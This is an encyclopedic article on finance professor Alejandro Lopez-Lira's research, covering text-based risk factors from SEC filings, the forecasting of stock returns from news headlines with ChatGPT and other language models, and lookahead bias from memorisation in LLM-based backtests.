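# Alejandro Lopez-Lira and the study of large language models in financial markets

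## Who is Alejandro Lopez-Lira, and what did he study before ChatGPT?

Alejandro Lopez-Lira is a finance professor at the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business. He largely uses machine learning and text to study asset pricing, the part of finance that explains and predicts the returns of stocks and other assets. He became widely known in 2023, when he and his Florida colleague Yuehua Tang asked whether ChatGPT could forecast stock returns. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. By 2023, he had spent about six years on older methods of textual analysis, which turn documents such as annual reports into numbers that researchers can test statistically.

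In his curriculum vitae, Lopez-Lira (2019) lists two bachelor's degrees with honours, in economics and in financial management, from the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM) in Mexico City, and a 2015 master's in economic theory from the same university. He then took a doctorate in finance at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania (2015–2020), where Jules van Binsbergen chaired his committee and João Gomes and Nikolai Roussanov also advised him. He was an assistant professor at BI Norwegian Business School before the University of Florida hired him at the same rank for the academic year 2021–22 (Alsup, 2021, *Meet Warrington's new faculty for 2021*). The University of Florida directory still lists him as an assistant professor.

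Lopez-Lira dates his interest in finance and AI to 2017. He told Sproule (2024), in *Market speculators get an edge through finance professor's new book*, that he had wanted to understand the risks in the economy by looking at what companies wrote about them in their annual reports. The project became *Risk Factors that Matter* (2018), his job-market paper (the paper a doctoral candidate presents when applying for professorships). He kept revising it until 2023.

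### Returns, risks and factors

Some stocks earn more than others over the same period. Economists call these differences the cross-section of returns, and their standard explanation is risk. A failed product is an idiosyncratic risk because it hurts one company, and an investor who holds hundreds of stocks hardly notices. Systematic risks, such as a recession abroad or a slump in consumer demand, hurt many companies at once. Holding more stocks does not remove them, so investors should want a higher average return for bearing them. A risk factor is a measure of one such common risk, usually the return on a portfolio that rises and falls with it. On slides for a Swedish House of Finance conference in August 2019, Lopez-Lira wrote that the purpose of risk factors is to explain simply why different companies earn different returns.

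Many factors are long-short portfolios, which use a signal to choose which stocks to buy and which to sell short, so that much of the overall market's movement cancels out. The usual benchmark is the five-factor model that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French published in 2015. It consists of the market's return and four long-short portfolios based on firms' size, profitability, investment and book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of a firm's equity divided by its market value).

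It is hard to know what these portfolios represent. Economists kept adding factors that explained returns earlier models had missed, and John Cochrane called the resulting collection a "factor zoo". Momentum, for instance, is a factor based on the tendency of stocks that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming. In slides discussing *Risk Factors that Matter*, Manela (2022) asked how anyone would reduce their "momentum risk". A manager can hedge against the dollar or find a second supplier, but there is no obvious equivalent for momentum.

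### The risks that firms name

Lopez-Lira set out to identify the risks from the firms' own descriptions. Since 2005, companies listed in the United States have had to describe their main risks in a section of the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lopez-Lira collected the reports from 2005 to 2020 and extracted 79,304 of these sections. He removed words that carry little information, such as "the", reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, and joined word pairs like "real estate" that lose their meaning when split.

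He then applied latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a 2003 method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each group, or topic, is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. LDA is unsupervised, so it needs no definition of currency risk or list of words that indicate it. Lopez-Lira set only the number of topics, at 25. For every firm and year, the algorithm returned 25 shares adding up to one, which he calls risk weights. A firm that spends a fifth of its risk section on international business has a weight of about 0.2 on that topic. He labeled the topics afterwards, with names such as "oil" or "China", by reading the most frequent words in each.

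Some of the weights were counterintuitive. In a 2019 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business magazine, he gave the example of Intel, whose reports gave the most weight to international markets, followed by production and demand, with technology only fourth. Apple's largest risk was also its international operations.

Earlier researchers had run LDA on all years at once, so the weights for an early year depended partly on reports that firms wrote later. This is lookahead bias, the error of testing a forecast with information that was not available on the forecast date. Lopez-Lira avoided it with an online version of the algorithm, which processes documents as they arrive. The same error is harder to avoid with an LLM. An LLM's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and for any earlier day they may include what happened next.

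If the weights capture real exposure, firms with similar weights should have stocks that move together, and they do. Across some 3.3 million pairs of firms, the average correlation between returns was 0.20, and moving from no similarity in disclosed risks to complete similarity added about 0.23. Few pairs are close to completely similar, however. The average pair scored 0.14 on a scale from zero to one, and an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the correlation by only about 0.03.

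Lopez-Lira then built one portfolio for each risk. Each portfolio has an exposure of one to its own risk and zero to the other 24, and among all the combinations of stocks that satisfy this, he chose the one with the smallest sum of squared holdings. With the firms' risk weights in a matrix *X*, one row per firm and one column per risk, the holdings are *w* = *X*(*X*′*X*)⁻¹*e*, where *e* is a vector with a one for the chosen risk and zeros elsewhere. He does not call these long-short portfolios, because there is no natural short side. A company that never mentions oil, for example, is not the opposite of an oil company. Between 2006 and 2019, risks related to innovation carried the highest premium, while investors earned nothing extra for exposure to China or to oil.

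Only systematic risks belong in a factor model, and Lopez-Lira changed how he identified them over the years. In the 2019 abstract, he described an econometric test that classified each risk as systematic or idiosyncratic. In the full text of December 2021, he used a simpler rule: he chose the four risks that affected the most firms in 2006 and kept them for the whole period. These were innovation, consumer demand, production and international risk, which took up an average of 36% of firms' risk sections. The rule is transparent and free of lookahead bias, though a risk that many firms mention may not affect them all at the same time. In the latest abstract, from January 2023, he returned to a formal method, using a second-level factor model to separate the systematic risks from the rest.

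He compared his four factors with standard models using alpha, the average return that a model's factors don't explain. The Gibbons–Ross–Shanken (GRS) test checks whether the alphas of a set of portfolios are all zero. A high statistic with a low p-value is evidence against the model.

| Portfolios to explain | Four firm-identified risks | Fama–French five factors |
|---|---|---|
| 49 industry portfolios | 0.88 (p = 68%) | 1.55 (p = 4.4%) |
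| 25 book-to-market portfolios | 1.83 (rejected) | 1.91 (rejected) |
| Both sets together | 1.52 (p = 6.1%) | 1.85 (p = 1.2%) |

Surprisingly, factors drawn only from text, without past prices, performed about as well as a model that economists developed by studying returns. But the sample covers only fourteen years, and failing to reject a model does not confirm it. The GRS statistic also tends to be lower when a model tracks the portfolios loosely, because noisier residuals make an alpha harder to distinguish from zero. The text-based factors explained an average of 63% of the variation over time, against 68% for the Fama–French model. They also could not explain the Fama–French profitability factor, which kept a clearly significant alpha. Lopez-Lira warned readers against treating the comparison as a horse race. In his January 2019 draft, he claimed that his factors characterised returns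 better than the leading models, but in later versions he changed this to "at least as well".

The paper still won the $10,000 best-paper award of Wharton's Jacobs Levy Center in 2019, according to his Wharton School profile. It also won the best-paper award at the first European Investment Forum Research Prize in Cambridge, which drew 67 submissions. The Western Finance Association gave him its award for doctoral candidates the same year.

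### Why managers would tell the truth

All of this depends on firms describing their risks honestly and in roughly the right proportions. A manager might prefer to hide the worst risk or bury it among thirty harmless ones. In *Why do managers disclose risks accurately?* (2021), an article in *Economics Letters*, Lopez-Lira argues that lawsuits make hiding risks more expensive than disclosing them.

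The reasoning is easiest to follow in the worked example that Lopez-Lira included in his job-market paper. Investors can sue a firm for failing to disclose a risk. Suing costs money, so they mostly do it over the risks with the greatest impact, and a court is more likely to dismiss the case if the report discussed the risk at length. Writing has a cost too, since managers must spend time with lawyers and accountants. For each risk the manager chooses a length *L* that minimises the two costs together:

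(*ar*)³/*L* + *d*³*L*²/2

Here *r* is the loss the firm expects from the risk, *a* reflects how costly lawsuits are, and *d* reflects how costly writing is. As the discussion gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. At the minimum, (*ar*)³/*L*² equals *d*³*L*, which gives *L* = (*a*/*d*)*r*, so length is proportional to the expected loss. Dividing by the total length of the section removes *a* and *d*, so the share of space a risk receives, which LDA estimates, equals its share of the firm's total expected loss.

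Exact proportionality results from the convenient cubes and squares. Under the more general conditions of the *Economics Letters* article, a larger risk still gets more space, but the conditions don't determine how much more. Lopez-Lira also documented that the SEC's rules meet those conditions, and accounting research had found that firms devoted more of the section to the types of risk they actually faced. The argument cannot cover risks that managers fail to foresee. Firms in some of the industries that Covid-19 hit hardest had barely mentioned pandemics in their reports.

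### Published predictors and mined ones

Lopez-Lira's other work from these years began with data rather than an economic story. He and Roussanov used machine learning to combine many signals into test portfolios whose returns no well-known factor model could explain. With van Binsbergen and Xiao Han, he wrote *Man versus Machine Learning*, on biases in earnings expectations. It began as a working paper in 2020, and RePEc, an economics bibliographic database, lists it as a 2023 article in *The Review of Financial Studies*, a leading finance journal.

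Many economists believe that a return pattern is more likely to last if it has a theory to explain it than if someone found it by mining a database. Lopez-Lira tested this belief with Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board and Tom Zimmermann of the University of Cologne in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022).

In the June 2024 version they examined 199 predictors from academic journals, each a firm characteristic that had been shown to predict returns. For every predictor they formed a long-short portfolio and measured its return after the original study's sample ended. For comparison, they generated signals by a deliberately mechanical method. They took 242 accounting and market variables as numerators and 65 of them as denominators, then formed both plain ratios and scaled yearly changes, which gave about 29,000 signals. For each published predictor, they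 kept every signal whose long-short return had a t-statistic above 2.0 in the years the original study had used. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and 2.0 is the conventional threshold for significance. This left roughly 6,000 signals for each published predictor.

Chen and colleagues then rescaled all the portfolios to earn 1% a month in the original sample. After the sample period, the published predictors kept 53% of that return on average and the mined ones 51%, so research and peer review added only 0.02 percentage points a month.

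The strongest signals mined from 1963 to 1980 returns alone concerned investment, share and debt issues, accruals, inventories and earnings surprises. Academics published all of these themes later, in several cases decades later. The signals' returns did not decline on average between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they fell to about 40% of their original level. The choice of data to mine matters. When 3,160 portfolios were built from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the significant ones had later returns of about zero.

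They also read the original papers for each predictor's explanation. Only 18% of the predictors were attributed to risk and 59% to mispricing (errors by investors), while 23% had no clear attribution to either. If a return is compensation for bearing a stable risk, it should survive publication, and might even grow as investors who have learned of the risk sell the exposed stocks and push their prices down. But the risk-based predictors lost about 71% of their return after the original sample, compared with 42% for the others. The gap between the groups is only marginally significant and rests on 36 predictors. The finding that a risk-based explanation gave no protection against decay is much firmer, with a p-value below 0.1%. Predictors backed by more rigorous mathematical models did even worse, but only 25 had any such model, too few to support a firm conclusion.

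An earlier version was more bluntly titled *Peer-Reviewed Theory Does Not Help Predict the Cross-section of Stock Returns*. The current title is a question, which suits the evidence better. The test covers research published between 1973 and 2016, and it concerns forecasting, whereas a mined ratio does not by itself explain why it works. The practical lesson for investors is to give little weight to where a predictor came from and much more to how it performs in data that was not used to find it. This also applies to *Risk Factors that Matter*. Its factors have the advantage of representing risks that companies can name, but on this evidence a convincing economic label does not guarantee that the returns will last.

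## What did he and Yuehua Tang find about ChatGPT and stock returns?

The ChatGPT paper started as a fun experiment to see what the chatbot could do. Lopez-Lira and Tang told Brewster (2023), in *The researchers that discovered ChatGPT can predict stock price movements*, that they had not necessarily expected such conclusive results. Until then, Tang had mostly studied mutual funds and hedge funds, and that work included a 2013 article in *The Journal of Finance* on the holdings that hedge funds hide. Tang has chaired their department at Florida since August 2026.

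Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) posted the first version of *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* in April 2023 and the latest in October 2025. In the latest version, they found that ChatGPT can tell good news from bad for a company's stock, and that its answers forecast how the price moves after the news is public. Investors could have profited only from the forecasts, and most of the profit would have come from bad news about smaller companies.

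### From a headline to a trade

They collected headlines about US-listed companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They chose the start date because the version of GPT-4 they used has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so it should not have learned how the stocks reacted. They matched the headlines to the database of RavenPack, a news analytics company, and kept only those it rated as fully relevant to the company. They also dropped repeated stories and headlines that merely reported a stock's rise or fall. This left 159,137 observations on 4,123 companies. About two thirds were press releases, and 82% came out overnight, which they define as after 4 p.m. or before 9 a.m.

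For each headline, they told GPT-4 to pretend to be a financial expert and asked whether the headline was good or bad for the company's stock price in the short term. The model had to answer YES for good news, NO for bad news or UNKNOWN, and then explain its answer in one sentence. They scored YES as 1, UNKNOWN as 0 and NO as −1. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero to make the results easier to reproduce.

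One headline from December 2023 read "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". Cigna and Humana are health insurers, and Cigna had been pursuing a merger. RavenPack's software scored the news 0.65 for Humana, which means good news. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's stock could lose the premium that investors expect when a buyer is interested.

Lopez-Lira and Tang don't report a return for Humana. Under their trading rules, a score of −1 puts the stock in the short leg of a long-short portfolio. If the headline comes out overnight, the strategy sells Humana short when the market next opens and buys it back at that day's close. Every stock in a leg gets the same weight, and the short leg held about 20 stocks on an average day, so Humana would make up about 5% of it. If the stock fell 2% between the open and the close, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the portfolio's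 return. The strategy wouldn't profit from any fall before the market opened.

### The first reaction and the drift

That overnight move is the initial reaction, and GPT-4 was very good at predicting its direction. Between the previous close and the open, stocks with positive scores rose an average of 1.27% and stocks with negative scores fell 1.79%. A portfolio that already held the right positions would have made money on 93% of days, or 89% for news released during trading hours.

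The 90% figure is the share of days on which a portfolio of around ninety stocks made money, not GPT-4's accuracy on individual headlines. A trader would have had to know the headlines in advance to earn these returns. The result does show that GPT-4's assessments of company news largely match the market's reaction, even though it had no specific training for the task.

Traders could have captured only the drift, the price movement that continued in the same direction after the first reaction. Between the open and the close, the long-short portfolio earned an average of 0.34% a day and made money on 58% of days. Its annualised Sharpe ratio, the average return relative to its volatility, was 2.97 before trading costs. Short-selling stocks with bad news contributed 0.26 of the 0.34 percentage points. The portfolio earned another 0.19% the next day and no significant return after that, so prices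 took about two days to absorb the news.

Even this depends on averaging over many stocks. Lopez-Lira told Brewster that ChatGPT's accuracy on any one headline was only 51%, "a little bit better than tossing a coin".

The drift was much larger for small companies, those below the 20th percentile of market value on the New York Stock Exchange. A change from NO to YES was associated with a difference in drift of about 0.98 percentage points for these companies and 0.17 for the rest. RavenPack's scores added no significant information about the drift once Lopez-Lira and Tang included GPT-4's.

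The speed of the price reaction also depended on the type of news. Prices reacted to earnings and clinical trials almost immediately, leaving no significant drift, but more slowly to insider trades, dividend announcements and healthcare conferences. In the first experiment, the chatbot kept answering "unknown" to headlines about executives selling stock because it had no information on how much they had sold. In the 2025 version, insider trades were among the topics where GPT-4 improved most on GPT-3.5.

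### Does it take a large model?

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the same headlines through 12 language models and concluded that the ability to forecast returns emerges as models become more complex. The table shows results for eight of the models, based on overnight news and before trading costs. OpenAI has not confirmed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Model | Parameters | Days right on initial reaction | Sharpe ratio of drift, all stocks | Small stocks | Other stocks |
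|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion (estimate) | 93% | 2.97 | 2.38 | 2.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion (estimate) | 93% | 1.66 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| Llama2-70b | 70 billion | 86% | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| BART-Large | 400 million | 86% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 3.32 |
| DistilBart | under 400 million | 87% | 1.26 | 0.32 | 2.95 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 55% | −0.11 | −0.52 | 0.20 |
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 53% | −0.64 | −1.12 | 0.07 |
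| FinBERT | 110 million | 90% | −0.33 | −0.46 | −0.13 |

GPT-4 clearly did best across all stocks, and the smallest models mostly failed. But outside the smallest companies (last column), BART-Large and DistilBart, released in 2019 and 2020, had higher Sharpe ratios than GPT-4 with less than a thousandth of its estimated size. GPT-4's overall lead therefore comes from small stocks, where no other model came close. Lopez-Lira and Tang describe the rankings in the two groups as very similar, which seems too generous to GPT-4.

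They also trained a simple classifier on past returns and numerical representations of the headlines. With OpenAI's representations, its Sharpe ratio was 2.53 for overnight news, not far behind GPT-4. It fell to 1.71 for news during trading hours, where the classifier had about a quarter as many examples to learn from. GPT-4 reached 2.63 on that news without any examples.

### Why prices would move slowly

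To explain the drift, Lopez-Lira and Tang built a theoretical model in which investors differ in how much information they can process. Attentive investors work out most of a headline's meaning at once. Inattentive investors grasp only part of it at first and the rest later. The first price after the news is a weighted average of the two groups' valuations:

*p*₁ = (*w*ₐ*μ*ₐ + *w*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ) / (*w*ₐ + *w*ᵢ)

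Here *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵢ are the valuations of the attentive and inattentive investors. The weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵢ reflect each group's share of the market and how strongly it trades on its valuation. Once the inattentive investors catch up, the price should on average reach *μ*ₐ, so the expected drift is *μ*ₐ − *p*₁. Suppose good news arrives about a $100 stock. If attentive investors now value it at $110, inattentive ones at $104, and the weights are equal, the price first rises to $107 and then drifts up another $3.

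Attentive investors could close the gap by buying more, but that is risky because people trading for reasons unrelated to the news may push the price the wrong way in the meantime. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. They tend to be greater for small stocks, which fewer sophisticated investors follow, and for bad news, because selling short is costly and many funds cannot do it. The theory therefore predicts the most drift in small stocks and after bad news, which is where Lopez-Lira and Tang found it.

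They add an LLM whose ability to extract information grows with its size and falls as the news gets more complex. Trading on the LLM's valuation loses money if the LLM is below a certain size. In the example, a trader relying on an LLM that valued the stock at $103 would sell at $107, just before the price rose, while a valuation of $109 would lead the trader to buy.

This fits the experiment only loosely, because the actual strategy buys any stock with good news, without comparing a valuation with the price. The strategy would have profited from the drift even with the $103 LLM, since that model correctly classified the news as good. GPT-1 and GPT-2 often got the direction wrong, which is a more basic problem. The theory is more convincing on why the drift exists than on why small models miss it.

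It also implies that markets become more efficient, meaning prices reflect available information more fully, if inattentive investors adopt LLMs that read news better than they do. The first price then moves closer to *μ*ₐ and the drift shrinks. If all inattentive investors used an LLM as capable as the attentive investors, the drift would disappear, along with the profits from trading on it.

The strategy's returns did decline, with its Sharpe ratio falling from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang consider this consistent with the spread of LLMs but acknowledge that market conditions also changed. The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT launched only in November 2022. The late-2021 figure also covers just 64 trading days.

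Investors may also use LLMs differently from how the theory assumes. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of a US wealth management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Those who adopted it increased their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. This could still reduce the drift, but by making attentive investors a larger share of the remaining stock pickers rather than by helping investors read the news better.

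### Could anyone have made money from it?

Before trading costs, a dollar invested in the strategy would have grown to about eight dollars by May 2024. Costs greatly reduce that gain because most news is relevant for only a day and the strategy replaces nearly its whole portfolio daily. Since the portfolio has both a long and a short side, a cost of 0.10% for buying and selling a position takes about 0.19 percentage points from the average daily return of 0.34%, which reduces the total gain to a little over 100%. At a cost of 0.20%, the strategy loses money.

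Lopez-Lira and Tang tested a slower version of the strategy that moves only a quarter of the way towards its target portfolio each day. This cut trading by about three quarters but also shrank the positions. At a trading cost of 0.10%, the Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.29 to 1.34. They assumed the same percentage cost for every stock, although small stocks usually cost more to trade.

Large investors would have gained little from the strategy. When Lopez-Lira and Tang weighted stocks by market value, the Sharpe ratio fell from 2.97 to 0.56 before costs, and a cost of only 0.05% made it negative. After bad news, shares in the smallest third of companies fell a further 0.70% during the day, while shares in the largest third rose 0.06%. The strategy still gained over 300% before costs without the smallest stocks and those priced at $5 or less, so the profits were not confined to tiny companies.

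The eight dollars also include gains from the strategy's best months, when nobody could have used GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. By early 2024 the Sharpe ratio had fallen to 1.22 before costs. Over the full sample, a cost of 0.10% lowered the ratio by about 1.7, and a similar drop in 2024 would have pushed it below zero.

### From first draft to journal

The first version covered a much shorter period, October 2021 to December 2022. LeCompte noted at the time, in *ChatGPT as Stock Sentiment Analyst*, that its returns were strong but were calculated before costs and came with large drawdowns (falls from an earlier peak). In another paper that month, *The Wall Street Neophyte*, Xie, Han, Lai and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT struggled to beat even logistic regression, a standard statistical method, when given tweets and past prices. This doesn't contradict the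 first version's results, because carefully filtered company news is a very different input from tweets.

By July 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang had added GPT-4 and older models. They reported then that the returns were strongest for small stocks and bad news, but attributed this to limits to arbitrage "rather than market inefficiencies". In the 2025 version, they call the drift an inefficiency that can persist because arbitrage is limited. This is a stronger claim, and a more natural description of prices that take two days to adjust to public news.

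On slides for a September 2024 presentation, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2024) wrote that markets do not absorb information immediately, and added "except for large stocks?" in brackets. The results by company size in the 2025 appendix largely justify their uncertainty about large stocks.

The paper had by then drawn attention well beyond universities. In an April 2024 draft, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2024) thanked seminar participants at Bloomberg, the asset manager AllianceBernstein, the Bank of Mexico and the SEC. The paper won the BlackRock best-paper award at a 2023 finance conference, and people have downloaded it more than 80,000 times from SSRN, an online library of working papers. Tang lists it as forthcoming in 2026 in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, one of the three leading finance journals.

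### Evidence from 2026

Newer research suggests that the results may depend on the choice of LLM. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven LLMs from different developers score the same 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as political risk and the clarity of management's answers. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

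It was 0.85 for sentiment, the measure closest to Lopez-Lira and Tang's good-or-bad question. This is fairly reassuring, but similar readings may not lead to similar profits. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on the initial reaction to overnight news, yet its Sharpe ratio on the drift was little more than half as high.

Lopez-Lira has also looked for information that prices miss in a much broader body of text. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used LLMs with fixed knowledge cutoffs to extract information from public text published before those cutoffs. This information was associated with companies' later performance and stock returns, even after accounting for standard valuation measures. That would be consistent with prices overlooking some public information, though this is quite different from testing for drift after a headline.

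The most direct way to test an LLM's stock picks is to record them before anyone knows the outcome. Chen and Pu (2026) did this in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* from April 2025 to January 2026. Every trading day, an LLM searched the web and scored each stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest US companies, from −5 to 5. They simulated buying the 20 highest-ranked stocks at the opening auction and selling them at the next day's opening. The portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. Its return after adjustment for the five Fama–French factors and momentum was 0.184% a day, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that.

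The lowest-ranked stocks performed no differently from the market, and the advantage of the top-ranked stocks faded quickly as Chen and Pu included more of them. They suggest that good news produces consistent signals online, while companies and social media obscure bad news.

Lopez-Lira and Tang found almost the reverse. Their strategy earned most of its money from bad news and almost nothing from large companies, whereas Chen and Pu's made its money by buying large companies. The live test therefore supports the general idea that an LLM can pick stocks, but it does not replicate Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy. It also covers only nine months and 20 stocks at a time, and its t-statistic of 2.46 is not far above the usual threshold of 2.0.

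## Why does he say that language models cannot be tested on the past?

Lopez-Lira and Tang began their headline sample in October 2021 because GPT-4's training data ended the month before. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) extends this precaution to all LLMs. It argues that nobody can measure a model's forecasting ability on a period that its training data cover, because the model may have memorized the outcome during training and be able to reproduce it. The paper won a 2026 research award from the Global Association of Risk Professionals, and Tang lists it as under revision for the journal *Management Science*.

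### Future knowledge in the model

Lookahead bias usually enters through the data. If a researcher uses fourth-quarter figures to forecast the third quarter, others can find the mistake by checking the dates. With an LLM, the bias can arise even when all the input predates the forecast period, because later events have shaped the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers.

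Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify the article as optimistic, while one whose training data include the 2008 financial crisis might classify it as negative. A researcher who used the second model could wrongly conclude that the tone of housing news had predicted the crash.

They call a task future-invariant if both models would give the same answer. A researcher can check this by asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. Extracting company names and reported figures, counting words and detecting a text's language are usually future-invariant, while judging sentiment, choosing the most important information and forecasting are not.

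A model's knowledge of later events can bias even tasks that seem like plain extraction. For example, when asked to list the risks in a 2007 earnings call, it may favour the ones that later came true.

### Why a correct answer proves nothing

Suppose a researcher wants to know what an LLM would have forecast at date *t*. The answer has to come from a model trained only on information available by then:

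*Y*\* = *δ*(*Q*; *θₜ*)

Here *Q* is the question with its input text, *θₜ* is the set of parameters that training up to date *t* would have produced, and *δ* is the rule that turns them into an answer. Usually no such model exists. The researcher instead observes the answer of a model with parameters *θ*, which come from training on everything, perhaps with an added instruction *P* to ignore later events:

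*Y* = *δ*(*Q*, *P*; *θ*)

If the model answers "up" and the stock did rise, the instruction may have worked and produced a genuine forecast. It is equally possible that the instruction failed and the model recalled the outcome. A wrong answer is no more informative, because it could be a genuine forecasting error or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time.

The proof assumes only that for every possible answer, some set of parameters would produce it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues then describe two worlds in which the real model behaves identically, but the missing model would have answered "up" in one and "down" in the other. The observed answer fits both worlds, so we cannot infer *Y*\* from it. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the same construction works for each one.

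They conclude that such outputs carry no information about the forecast the researcher wanted. The result is this strong because they assume nothing about how *θ* relates to *θₜ*. A researcher might reasonably assume more, for instance that a model has stored little about a small company on an uneventful day. That assumption would allow the forecasts to count as evidence, but it could be wrong, and the proof shows that it needs support from something other than the forecasts themselves.

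### How much GPT-4o remembers

To show that the danger is real, Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data end in October 2023. They gave it only a date and the name of a series, such as the S&P 500 index, and asked for the value. For dates after the cutoff, they told the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025, which encouraged it to attempt an answer.

| Series | Average error, January 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
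|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

The index errors after the cutoff exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a model that repeats an old level has larger errors the further the market rises. The direction of daily changes is a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's S&P 500 figures moved in the right direction on 81% of days before the cutoff and 46% after it.

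Given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal* before the cutoff, GPT-4o also identified the month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For headlines published after the cutoff, these figures fell to 21% and 8%. The model recalled share prices more accurately for large companies. Its average error for month-end prices from 2014 to 2023 was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth.

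In one of the additional tests, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's two previous closing values and asked for the next close. For dates before the cutoff, it got the direction right 81% of the time. When they asked it to "forecast" the same number, its accuracy fell to 49%. Evidently, the model doesn't always use an outcome it has memorized when it makes a forecast. By the logic of the proof, however, the low score doesn't show that its forecasts were made without memorized outcomes.

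They also looked for memorization in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning inside a model. They embedded unfinished sentences that gave a date and an indicator, such as US GDP growth, but stopped just before the figure. They then trained a regression on five years of these embeddings to predict the next value. For inflation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual figures, compared with 0.33 for a simple five-year average. For GDP growth, the correlation was slightly negative.

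This is weaker evidence than the recall tests. Sentences about neighbouring months probably have similar embeddings, so the regression may just carry recent values forward. That would work well for inflation, which changes slowly, and badly for GDP growth. Embeddings of the date alone did almost as well for inflation, at 0.88. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take this as a sign that the embeddings link dates to economic conditions, but it fits the simpler explanation too.

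### Telling the model to ignore the future

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything it knows from after a chosen date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o an artificial cutoff of December 2010 and asked for the first official estimate of US GDP growth in each quarter. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell on the correct side of 2.5%. Accuracy was 97.6% for quarters before the artificial cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it, compared with 40% for quarters after the model's real cutoff.

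The 98.0% comes from a test in which only the system message (the background instructions that precede a conversation) mentioned 2010. That message presented the false cutoff as a fact and contained no instruction to ignore anything. When the user's message also included an instruction to use only knowledge up to 2010, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and scored 69% on the rest. The 40% is based on at most six quarters, and the model got the direction of change right in all of them.

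A daily version of the test is more convincing. They asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's close and told it not to use any knowledge from after the previous day. With this instruction, the average error over more than 8,000 trading days rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the 38 refusals do not show that a firm instruction works, because a refusal looks the same whether the model cannot use the information or is withholding it. To follow the instruction, a model would also have to know when each fact became public. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study in which LLMs remembered the economic calendar only roughly, sometimes missing dates by several days.

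### Hiding the company

Masking removes names, dates and numbers from a text so that a model cannot identify the firm or period. In a thorough version called entity neutering, an LLM replaces them with placeholders such as "name_x" and "number_a". Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of earnings calls this way and asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year.

One statement came from Ethan Allen, a furniture company. The masked text still mentioned a retail division, design centers and a change in the tax laws, and GPT-4o correctly named the company and the quarter, the first of 2018. The model recognised all 74 of Apple's calls and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of them. In the wider sample, it identified 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones.

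A model can recognise a company without knowing what its stock did next. GPT-4o also recognised every call by Meta and Microsoft, but it got the quarter and year right only about 2% of the time. Without the date, it could not match a call to the next day's price, although it might still know that the company prospered over the following decade. Some of the recognition is inference rather than memory. Given masked headlines grouped by company and month, GPT-4o identified the company in 21% of cases before the cutoff and 29% after it, when it could not have memorised the news.

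Lopez-Lira and his colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found evidence supporting masking. Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela and two co-authors proposed a form of masking called entity neutering and found that the masked text predicted returns about as well as the original. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin found that anonymized headlines produced better forecasts than the originals within the training period. They suggested that a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its forecasts more than memorized outcomes improve them.

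Lopez-Lira and colleagues answer that a model may pick up on other clues, such as the industry, even when it cannot name the company. They add that removing enough detail to hide the company also makes the news less useful for prediction. News that some company faces weak demand does not identify it but has little predictive value, while news of weak Chinese demand for a smartphone maker in late 2018 clearly refers to Apple.

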